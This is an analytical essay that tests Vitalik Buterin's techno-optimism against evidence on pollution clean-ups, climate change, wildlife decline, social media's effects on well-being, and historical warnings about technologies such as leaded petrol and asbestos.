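Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to about 30 in 2024, which is still six times the WHO guideline. The clean-up also did harm. In the winter of 2017, people in some northern villages went cold because officials had removed their coal stoves before the gas supply was ready. Cutting pollution also removed sulphur particles that had been reflecting sunlight, and Bjørn Samset and colleagues (2025) estimated that East Asia's clean-up since about 2010 has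 warmed the world by roughly 0.07°C.

### Solar power

Solar panels come closest to a new invention displacing a harmful one. They cost less than 1% of what they did in 1975. Their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by about 89%.

This pattern means that somebody has to buy expensive early panels before cheap ones can exist. The American space programme bought some in the 1950s and 1960s. Japan and Germany later subsidised panels for ordinary roofs, and Chinese manufacturers greatly expanded production to meet the demand. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, 2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that expanded the market. Law helped here mostly by paying for a new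 technology, rather than by restricting an old one as the laws on acid rain and ozone did.

But cheap solar panels have not yet repaired the damage. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, projects that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid another 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, enough to offset about two thirds of the growth in emissions from rising energy demand.

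### Climate change

The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from coal would warm the Earth, and governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992. Yearly fossil emissions have roughly quadrupled since 1960. CSIRO projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, a 0.4% fall probably due in part to a temporary oil shortage caused by the Iran conflict. Total emissions, which include those from deforestation and other land-use changes, rose to 43.3 billion tonnes.

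The past 12 years have been the 12 warmest on record, according to WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, the first month above 2°C in the dataset it uses. A record El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, explains part of that month's heat. Averaged over 20 years, warming is about 1.4 to 1.5°C. But the rate of warming has roughly doubled since the late twentieth century, and if the current rate continues, the long-term average will reach 2°C in the 2040s.

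Estimates of how many people this will kill vary enormously:

- The WHO projected in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea.
- Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming passes 4°C, but only 9 million if it stays near 2.4°C.
- Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) projected 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people each year by 2100 with very high emissions. In a population of 10 billion, that would be about 7 million a year.

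These studies cover different years, causes and amounts of warming, so they conflict less than they seem to. Current policies would probably lead to a little under 3°C of warming by 2100, which makes the highest figures less likely. None of the three studies includes deaths from wars or collapsing states.

Cold still kills far more people than heat. Qi Zhao and colleagues (2021) attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold and 0.5 million to heat between 2000 and 2019, and found that the share of deaths due to cold had fallen by more than the share due to heat had risen. Warming may have reduced total deaths from temperature so far, though better heating and health care could also explain the fall. A worldwide average can hide differences between countries. As warming continues, hot, poor countries will suffer most, while some cold, rich ones may have fewer deaths.

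### Wildlife

The best-known measure of wildlife is the Living Planet Index, which WWF and the Zoological Society of London publish. The 2026 edition reports that populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that this does not mean 73% of wild animals have disappeared, although many people read it that way. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% were declining, 43% increasing and 7% stable.

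The average can fall so far because the index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the changes together. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 1 and another rises from 100 to 200. Their sizes have changed by factors of 0.01 and 2, and the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 2), or about 0.14. That is an average decline of 86%, even though the total number of animals rose from 200 to 201.

Brian Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, found that excluding the 2.4% of populations with the steepest declines turned an average fall of more than 50% into a slight rise. Anna Toszogyova and colleagues (2024) argued that the calculation also detects declines more readily than increases. These are good reasons to distrust the headline figure. But the populations that Leung's team excluded may be the ones that most need help, and WWF argues in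 its *Living Planet Report 2026* that other measures of biodiversity show similar trends.

Extinction is easier to interpret, but it cannot be reversed. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, concluded in 2019 that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species extinct since 1500 and that about a million species of all kinds were at risk. Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) found that recorded extinctions peaked about a century ago, mostly because rats and other introduced animals wiped out many island species early on. The main threat now is habitat loss, so past extinction rates may not predict future ones.

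Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century, far more than ever before, using faster ships and explosive harpoons. This happened after kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, a change sometimes cited as an example of technology saving whales. Many species began to recover only after countries restricted whaling and then agreed to stop commercial hunting from 1986.

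### Chemicals that stay and air that kills

Nielsen thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and he mentions the insecticide DDT. But chemicals can remain in the environment after people stop using them. PFAS, a large family of chemicals in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam, hardly break down at all. In 2000 the manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, one of the worst PFAS, and the level of PFOS in Americans' blood then fell by more than 85% in less than 20 years. Manufacturers then replaced some of the old chemicals with related ones that also persist. Ian Cousins and colleagues (2022) found that rain almost everywhere contained certain PFAS at levels above American health guidelines for drinking water. Water companies can filter these chemicals out of tap water, but not out of rain.

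Air pollution is the deadliest environmental problem today. The *State of Global Air* report for 2025 attributed 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to it, or about one death in eight. About 2.8 million of these were due to smoke inside homes, largely from wood, dung and charcoal, which people burned long before industry. Those families would be better off with electricity and gas. Estimates of deaths from fossil fuel pollution range from about 1 million a year (Erin McDuffie and colleagues, 2021) to 5.1 million (Jos Lelieveld and colleagues, 2023), partly because researchers disagree about how much harm each extra particle does.

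Even the lower estimate is about four times the number of deaths that Uppsala recorded from organised violence in 2025. Life expectancy figures already include these deaths, though, so subtracting them from the gains would count them twice. Future deaths from climate change are a separate harm because they are not in any figure yet.

### Are the forests growing?

Buterin writes that forest areas are increasing in many parts of the world. This is true in many places, including much of Europe, China and India, but the world as a whole is still losing forest. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that the net loss was about 4.1 million hectares a year over the past decade, an area about the size of Switzerland. In the 1990s, it was 10.7 million hectares a year.

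The net figure treats a new plantation as equal to an old rainforest. It subtracts almost 7 million hectares of new forest a year from about 11 million hectares of deforestation. The carbon figures are less encouraging, because permanent deforestation releases about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and reforestation offsets only half of that, according to UNN's *Global CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tons*. Buterin's sentence is accurate, but it describes a loss that is slowing, so forests are a weak example of a repaired problem.

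### Does pollution fall as countries get richer?

Some economists think environmental repair follows a general pattern, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to care about clean air and pay for it. They call this the environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar pattern for inequality. If E is pollution per person and y is income per person, the usual equation is:

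ln E = a + b₁ ln y + b₂ (ln y)²

When b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve is an upside-down U, and pollution peaks at an income of exp(−b₁/(2b₂)). Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found in *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995) that most of the air and water pollutants they studied peaked before income per person reached $8,000 in 1985 prices. They warned that the decline after the peak was not automatic, and said stricter laws were the most likely reason for it.

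David Stern's *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004) argues that the statistics behind the curve are weak. Many early studies relied heavily on data from rich countries, and the result changes when researchers add poorer ones. Stern and Michael Common found that sulphur emissions peaked at an income of about $9,000 in a sample of rich countries, but at more than $100,000, a level hardly any country has reached, in a worldwide sample. Stern also found that poorer countries sometimes adopt clean standards soon after rich ones do. Like the Preston curve for life expectancy, the whole curve can shift over time, so a country can clean up before it is rich.

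The evidence on carbon dioxide is mixed. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. The 40 produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, and some of them import goods whose production pollutes other countries. The curve describes some local pollutants fairly well, but it is a poor reason to expect growth alone to solve climate change.

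### What the repaired problems have in common

Abbatt (2020), in *Air*, a chapter of *Earth 2020*, suggests that people repaired the atmosphere relatively quickly partly because they could see the damage, in London's smog and in satellite images of the ozone hole. The climate scientist Niklas Höhne told The National that acid rain was easier to fix because it came from a small number of large plants and the technology was clear. A cheap substitute and reversible damage also helped:

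| Problem | Visible harm | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Reversible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acid rain | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Ozone loss | With instruments | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
| Chinese city air | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Climate change | Partly | No | For some uses | Not for centuries |
| Species loss | Partly | No | Rarely | No |
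| PFAS | No | Yes | For some uses | Barely |

A problem with many producers can still be solved, as with London's many fireplaces, at least if the government pays for the conversion. Reversibility separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table. This is partly true by definition, because we would never call a problem repaired if its damage were permanent.

Some pollution clears much faster than other pollution once emissions stop. In a simple model, people add an amount E of a pollutant each year and nature removes a fraction δ of whatever is there. The stock levels off at E/δ, and if emissions stop, the share remaining after t years is e^(−δt). Rain and wind remove smoke within days, so a city's air improves almost as soon as people stop burning coal. CFC-12, one of the main ozone-destroying gases, stays in the air for about 100 years on average, so about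 61% of it remains 50 years after emissions stop. Carbon dioxide has no single removal rate, but a sizeable part of it stays in the air for thousands of years.

Delaying action on smoke therefore means that more people die in the meantime, whereas delaying action on carbon dioxide also leaves every later generation with a warmer world. Solar panels can help stop carbon dioxide from building up in the air, but they can't remove what is already there. Machines can remove it, though so far only in tiny amounts and at great expense. To undo the damage from climate change, version N+1 would have to include something like those machines.

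### Planetary boundaries

Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 that nine natural processes keep the Earth stable, and that each has a limit within which people can live safely. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) reports that humanity has now crossed seven of the nine limits. The seventh was for ocean acidification, which the 2025 assessment found had crossed its limit, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. In that assessment, only ozone depletion and fine particles in the air were still within their limits, and these are the areas where people have made the most deliberate repairs.

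Critics question whether all these limits exist. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no known global tipping point, so their limits are largely arbitrary. Nitrogen fertiliser, for instance, pollutes particular rivers but also feeds billions of people. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm (2018) argued that the limit for biodiversity has no scientific basis, and that a "safe" limit could encourage governments to let nature decline until it reaches that limit.

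Rockström and colleagues replied that a boundary marks where risk begins to rise, not a tipping point. They set each one early on purpose because nobody knows exactly where the danger lies. This is a sensible way to manage risk. Crossing seven boundaries is therefore a warning about rising risk, but it does not show that seven systems are collapsing.

People became healthier and richer during the decades in which they crossed most of these boundaries. Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues (2010) called this the "environmentalist's paradox" and considered several explanations. One is that human welfare depends mostly on food, and farming has improved even as other parts of nature have declined. Another is that technology has made people less dependent on nature. A third is that the harm takes time to arrive. The first two would support Buterin's optimism, while the third would mean that today's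 life expectancy partly reflects damage whose effects people have not yet felt. The team found the strongest support for the food explanation but could not rule out a delay.

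## Whether social media has done more harm than good

It is harder to tell whether people would be better off without social media than without coal smoke, because billions of people choose to open social media every day and nobody wanted the smoke for its own sake.

### How far Buterin has changed his mind

In 2023, Buterin listed social media among the technologies whose critics had turned out wrong, while accepting that it had problems. In the same essay, he recommended better tools for blocking people on Twitter, detecting scams and separating truth from misinformation, so that people would have less reason to fight over censorship. He called this "info-defense", meaning protection against harms where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is. Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2024, he again treated false posts and coordinated manipulation as problems that better tools could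 reduce. By late 2025 he was arguing that betting on future events encourages people to seek the truth more than social media does, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin argues prediction markets promote truth-seeking behavior on emotionally charged topics* (2025).

In his October 2026 essay, Buterin makes a different complaint, about the algorithm that chooses what users see. He suspects that if he saw a post praising Hitler, he would click on it out of morbid curiosity. The algorithm would count the click as interest and show him ten more, then a hundred. He now posts mostly through Firefly, an app that combines X with three smaller networks and leaves out X's algorithm, and he feels much better for it. He still values the information he gets from X, and he thinks its algorithm has improved since early 2025.

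Buterin therefore objects to one way of designing social media more than to social media itself, and in the essay he does not withdraw his earlier claim. But he also writes that these feeds affect people in powerful ways they may not notice. If he is right, heavy use is poor evidence that users benefit. His own experience can't settle the matter, because he changed apps while the mood on X was also changing.

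### What happens when people log off

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked each person how much they would have to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. Of the 1,661 who would accept less than $102, they paid a random group to leave.

People who left Facebook in the experiment gained about an hour a day, and spent much of it watching television alone or seeing friends and family. Their well-being, measured by questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. The experiment excluded the users who valued Facebook most, who might have lost more by leaving.

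In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report a much larger study of about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, drew the sample from its adult American users, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the other for only the first week.

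By the end, the six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and the six-week Instagram group scored 0.041 better. The Facebook result would move an average person to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes at once (Reason, 2025). Allcott and colleagues found signs that the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25, but they had not planned those comparisons as main tests. Feeds may also be more unpleasant than usual just before an election, which would exaggerate the benefit of leaving.

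Smaller experiments have had conflicting results. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten studies with 4,674 participants and found that taking a break from social media had no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Most of the breaks were short, so people may have missed the apps before they had time to benefit from the break.

All of these experiments remove a few people from a network that everyone else still uses. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, instead studies Facebook's arrival at whole colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. Using a large national health survey, the paper compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's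 arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job.

The harm was greatest among students who seemed most likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no algorithmic news feed for almost all of this period, and students used it on computers rather than phones. Buterin may be right about algorithms, but these results suggest that seeing other people's apparently better lives can do harm even without them.

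A small average effect can still matter when billions of people use something. Suppose mental health follows a bell curve and the 10% of people with the worst mental health are depressed. If everyone's mental health worsens by 0.09 standard deviations, the share past the same threshold rises to 11.7%, or about one extra case for every six existing ones.

### The dispute about teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case for much greater harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between 2010 and 2015, smartphones and social media replaced much of the time that teenagers had spent playing, sleeping and seeing friends. He thinks girls suffered most because they used visual platforms such as Instagram more and compared themselves with what they saw. In American surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year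 rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt finds similar changes in several other English-speaking countries and in Scandinavia, which makes a purely American cause less likely.

The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a 2024 review in *Nature* that Haidt had mistaken correlation for cause. Teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online, and Odgers thinks poverty, violence and discrimination deserve more attention. Luisa Fassi and colleagues (2025) found that British teenagers with a mental health condition spent about 50 minutes a day longer on social media than those without one. That fits either explanation, since the survey questioned them only once.

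Orben and Andrew Przybylski had earlier analyzed data on more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States (2019). They ran thousands of versions of the analysis, because the choice of questions and adjustments can change the result. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined social media with television and other screens, and boys with girls. The link is several times stronger when only girls and social media are considered.

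Orben doesn't claim that social media is harmless. In a 2022 study of British data, she and her colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use later, so both sides of the debate over which comes first may be partly right.

Haidt's explanation seems to require a much larger effect than the experiments on adults found. If depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and depression is defined by a fixed threshold, a rise from 12% to 29% requires the average girl's mental health to worsen by about 0.6 standard deviations, about seven times the effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Social media could still have caused most of the rise if it harms girls of 13 far more than students of 20, or if the harm builds up over years. But no experiment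 has found an effect that large, and the biggest experiments excluded everyone under 18.

Recent reviews are similarly cautious. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the whole population, though it might harm some teenagers and help others. In 2025 more than 120 researchers signed a statement led by Valerio Capraro. Most agreed that heavy social media use is associated with poor sleep, distraction and other problems, but that evidence of causation is limited. American teenagers' depression rate dropped from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, even though they continued to use social media. The pandemic probably inflated the 2021 figure, so this drop is weak evidence against Haidt's argument.

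### Why people use something they would pay to end

When people use a product heavily and say they value it highly, that normally suggests it benefits them. This evidence is less convincing for social media, because someone who quits alone can miss what everyone else is talking about. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, measured this effect with more than 1,000 American college students.

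On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. The researchers told students that a mass deactivation might really take place, so their answers could have consequences.

Let U be a TikTok user's welfare when everyone uses the app, A when she alone leaves, and N when everyone leaves:

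1. She wants $59 to leave alone, so U − A = 59.
2. She would pay $28 for everyone to leave, so N − U = 28.
3. Adding the two gives N − A = 87.

Being off TikTok is therefore worth $87 more to her when nobody else is on it, because much of the cost of leaving comes from other people still using the app. An economist who knew only her first answer would conclude that TikTok benefits her by $59, but her second answer implies a loss of $28.

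The study estimates that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed, so a slight majority of Instagram users were not. Some students may have claimed to want to leave because it sounded responsible. A month without TikTok at one university is also very different from a world without it.

Habit is another reason to doubt that people benefit from social media just because they use it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people rewards for using their phones less, and tools for setting their own limits. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

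People may also care about more than their mood. In the 2020 Facebook study, half of the users wanted at least $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks, yet those who left felt slightly better. After a month away, they wanted at most 14% less money to stay off. Perhaps they still underestimated how much better they felt. But someone can reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in return for news, customers or contact with distant relatives. The experiments therefore weaken the case that social media must be good because people value it, but they don't prove that it does more harm than good.

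Buterin's other everyday examples have less of this problem. A person with an online map doesn't make life harder for a neighbour without one, so willingness to pay is a better guide to what maps are worth.

### Australia's attempt to make everyone leave together

If teenagers stay on social media because their friends are there, an age limit could help them where individual willpower can't. Haidt wants a minimum age of 16 partly for this reason. Australia introduced one on 10 December 2025. Large platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Courts can fine platforms that don't up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty.

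In the first weeks, platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This number is a better measure of compliance than of the effect on children, because one child can have several accounts and some teenagers got around the age checks. Teenagers whose friends have all found a way back on also still face pressure to join them.

The ban's effect on mental health will be hard to measure because the law applied everywhere in Australia at once. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but many 16-year-olds have younger friends who are no longer on the same apps. Comparing Australia with New Zealand would avoid that problem, but anything else that changed in only one country could distort the results. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, in northern England, that should give clearer answers because it limits social media for randomly chosen school year groups,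 so classmates cut back together.

### Community Notes

Surveys of mood also miss political effects. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts surged on German Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use. The link was much weaker during local internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that the posts contributed to the violence. Social media can also help people challenge their rulers. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) found that the spread of the social network VK increased protests against electoral fraud in Russia in 2011. However, governments can also use such networks for surveillance.

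Buterin's favoured remedy for false posts is Community Notes, a system on X that lets volunteers write corrections and rate one another's. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings, without asking anyone's politics. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user u gives note n as:

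r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a baseline, and iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes in general. The term fᵤfₙ is high when the note's slant matches the user's. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's appeal to users with different slants, and X normally requires it to reach about 0.4.

Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and users lean either right (f = 1) or left (f = −1). Both sides rate note A at 0.8, so its iₙ is 0.5 and X shows it. The right rates note B at 1.0 and the left rates it at 0.2. The average of the two sides is 0.6, so note B's iₙ is 0.3 and X doesn't show it. If nine tenths of note B's raters were on the right, it would win a simple vote with an average of 0.92, but its iₙ would still be 0.3.

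The notes that pass this test are usually accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely correct. But most proposed notes never pass, and a rule that requires agreement will tend to fail on the questions that divide people most. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election and found that 74% had an accurate proposed note that X did not show to all users.

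Notes also arrive late. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some corrections about the war in Gaza appeared a day after the original posts, when people had already made up their minds. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposting would have happened before the note. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear reduction in engagement with misleading posts when X first introduced the system widely, probably because of this delay.

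Buterin suggested giving more weight to raters whose early votes match the consensus two days later, which might speed up the process. He also worried that Russian accounts were voting together to remove notes about Ukraine. These weaknesses matter more now that other platforms have copied the idea. In 2025 Meta began accepting notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to replace its fact-checking programme, according to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*.

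But faster notes would do little about Buterin's 2026 complaint. He thinks posts praising Hitler got him to click, and a factual correction under them would not have stopped the algorithm from treating his clicks as interest.

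## Whether warnings about new technologies have always been wrong

Buterin wrote in 2023 that critics of social media and other inventions have "invariably turned out wrong". He was judging each invention on balance, so it could have done some harm as long as it did more good. To test his claim, we need to know who warned about which technology, and what happened afterwards.

### Old fears about familiar things

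Pessimists Archive, a podcast and website, collects old warnings about new inventions, such as claims that telephones would ruin social life, that bicycles would make people ill and that novels would corrupt the young. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* quotes the podcast's first episode, in which the producers call such fears "foolish" and ask why we can't trust our own history. Feifer (2018), who makes the podcast with Louis Anslow, accepts that today's fears may prove justified but says that the record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong".

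In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that writing extended memory instead, and that a long run of failed predictions should make us more sceptical of the next. Victorian doctors feared that the shaking of trains would damage passengers' nerves, and some people thought telephones would cause deafness, according to Diseases of Modern Life's *The Victorians had the Same Concerns about Technology as We Do*.

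In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, tried to explain such resistance by studying about six centuries of disputes over coffee, margarine, tractors, recorded music and other innovations. He argues that people mostly oppose an innovation because they fear losing income, status or a way of life, and that they often present this as concern for public safety. American dairy farmers, for example, campaigned against margarine as unhealthy, and a few states made sellers dye it pink to put off buyers.

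Some popular examples of pessimism are not genuine. An American patent official supposedly declared in 1899 that everything had already been invented, but the line comes from a joke in the magazine *Punch*. Conversable Economist's *Technological Pessimism and Too Good to Check Quotations* (2012) mentions it alongside similar quotations, including an 1876 memo from the telegraph company Western Union. Even genuine quotations of this kind are irrelevant here, because someone who expects the telephone to fail is not warning that it will do harm.

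### Critics who were right about the effects

Some old fears look foolish mainly because we now like what the critics feared. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press and later worried that it would weaken the Church's authority. English rulers feared printed criticism of the monarch and said restrictions would keep the peace. Both were right about the effects. Martin Luther's supporters printed his pamphlets in huge numbers, the Church split within a few decades, and wars of religion killed millions of people. Most of us still think printing did far more good than harm.

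Quillette describes two more warnings, both of which came true. The Luddites feared that machines would replace skilled craft with factory drudgery, and twentieth-century moralists feared that cars would make casual sex easier.

Victorians also complained that sulphurous fumes from steam trains were choking passengers on the London Underground. A government committee investigated the air in the tunnels in 1897. The first lines switched to electric trains in 1905, which removed the fumes.

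The verdict on a warning can change when the product changes. The first margarines, made from beef fat, were probably no worse for people than butter, so the dairy farmers were wrong. But in the twentieth century manufacturers began to use partly hydrogenated oils, which contain trans fats that cause heart disease. American regulators largely banned these oils in 2018.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns unevenly. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but the company could not patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died of lead poisoning.

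The US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger of leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. An official committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, saw no good reason for a ban and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for most of that research for the next forty years.

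In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

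Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield (2011) estimated that removing lead from petrol prevents about 1.2 million early deaths worldwide each year and is worth about $2.4 trillion annually. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about small changes in IQ and blood pressure, but even a tenth of the estimated deaths would be 120,000 a year.

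### Asbestos

The warning about asbestos came earlier still. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency study of past hazards, dates it to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was sharp and jagged and injured people who breathed it. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it covered, and Britain introduced dust rules for parts of the industry the next year. Scientists linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and the EU followed in 1999.

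By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the agency expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. The diseases take decades to develop, so people who breathed the dust before the ban are still dying. A Dutch study from 1999 estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 people and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. In the United States, companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims by 2002, according to the research organisation RAND.

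Asbestos also saved lives by preventing fires, and these should be weighed against the deaths it caused. But using it for another three decades after 1965 probably did more harm than good, because other materials could have served many of the same purposes.

Leaded petrol and asbestos are enough to refute "invariably". Buterin could reply that he meant inventions as broad as telephones and aeroplanes, and that leaded petrol was only one way to run a car. Henderson, for example, objected to the fuel but not to cars. Warnings against a whole field of technology do seem to have a poor record, so this version of the claim is more plausible. It is also much less useful, because regulators usually have to decide about a particular product, and many warnings about particular products have come true.

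### How many alarms were false

The European Environment Agency's reports can't be used to estimate how often warnings come true, because of how the editors chose their cases. For the 2001 report, they picked 14 well-known hazards that scientists already understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. Most contributors had played some part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning, second-hand smoke and other cases, and again people had ignored the warnings in most of them.

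In 2001, the editors looked for false alarms and asked industry representatives for examples. One suggestion was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which listed about 25. The editors proposed to print the strongest half dozen, but the people who had recommended the list declined because the examples had not held up well enough.

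Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 report. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, many from critics of regulation. They accepted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
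| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting created other risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Apart from saccharin, the false alarms were about irradiated food, an expected return of swine flu in 1976 and a maize disease. The last two were not warnings about technology. But the precaution against swine flu was a technology, a vaccine that 40 million Americans received in a hurry. Officials stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came.

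The list of supposed false alarms contained seven times as many real risks as proven false alarms. But 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was baseless and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, yet Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no regulator acted on it. Some undecided cases have since become clearer. A review for the WHO by Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024) found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. If every undecided or unregulated fear was unfounded, the total would rise from 4 to 47, or just over half. That total is too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

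The 88 cases are also all warnings that somebody had already called false alarms, so the list is not a random sample and leaves out most warnings that everyone accepts were right.

### Technologies that disappeared

Pessimists Archive has the opposite problem. Feifer describes reading old predictions of doom about "innovations now taken for granted". People take an innovation for granted only if they keep using it, and they are more likely to keep using one that does little harm. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted and leaving out those that failed or were abandoned.

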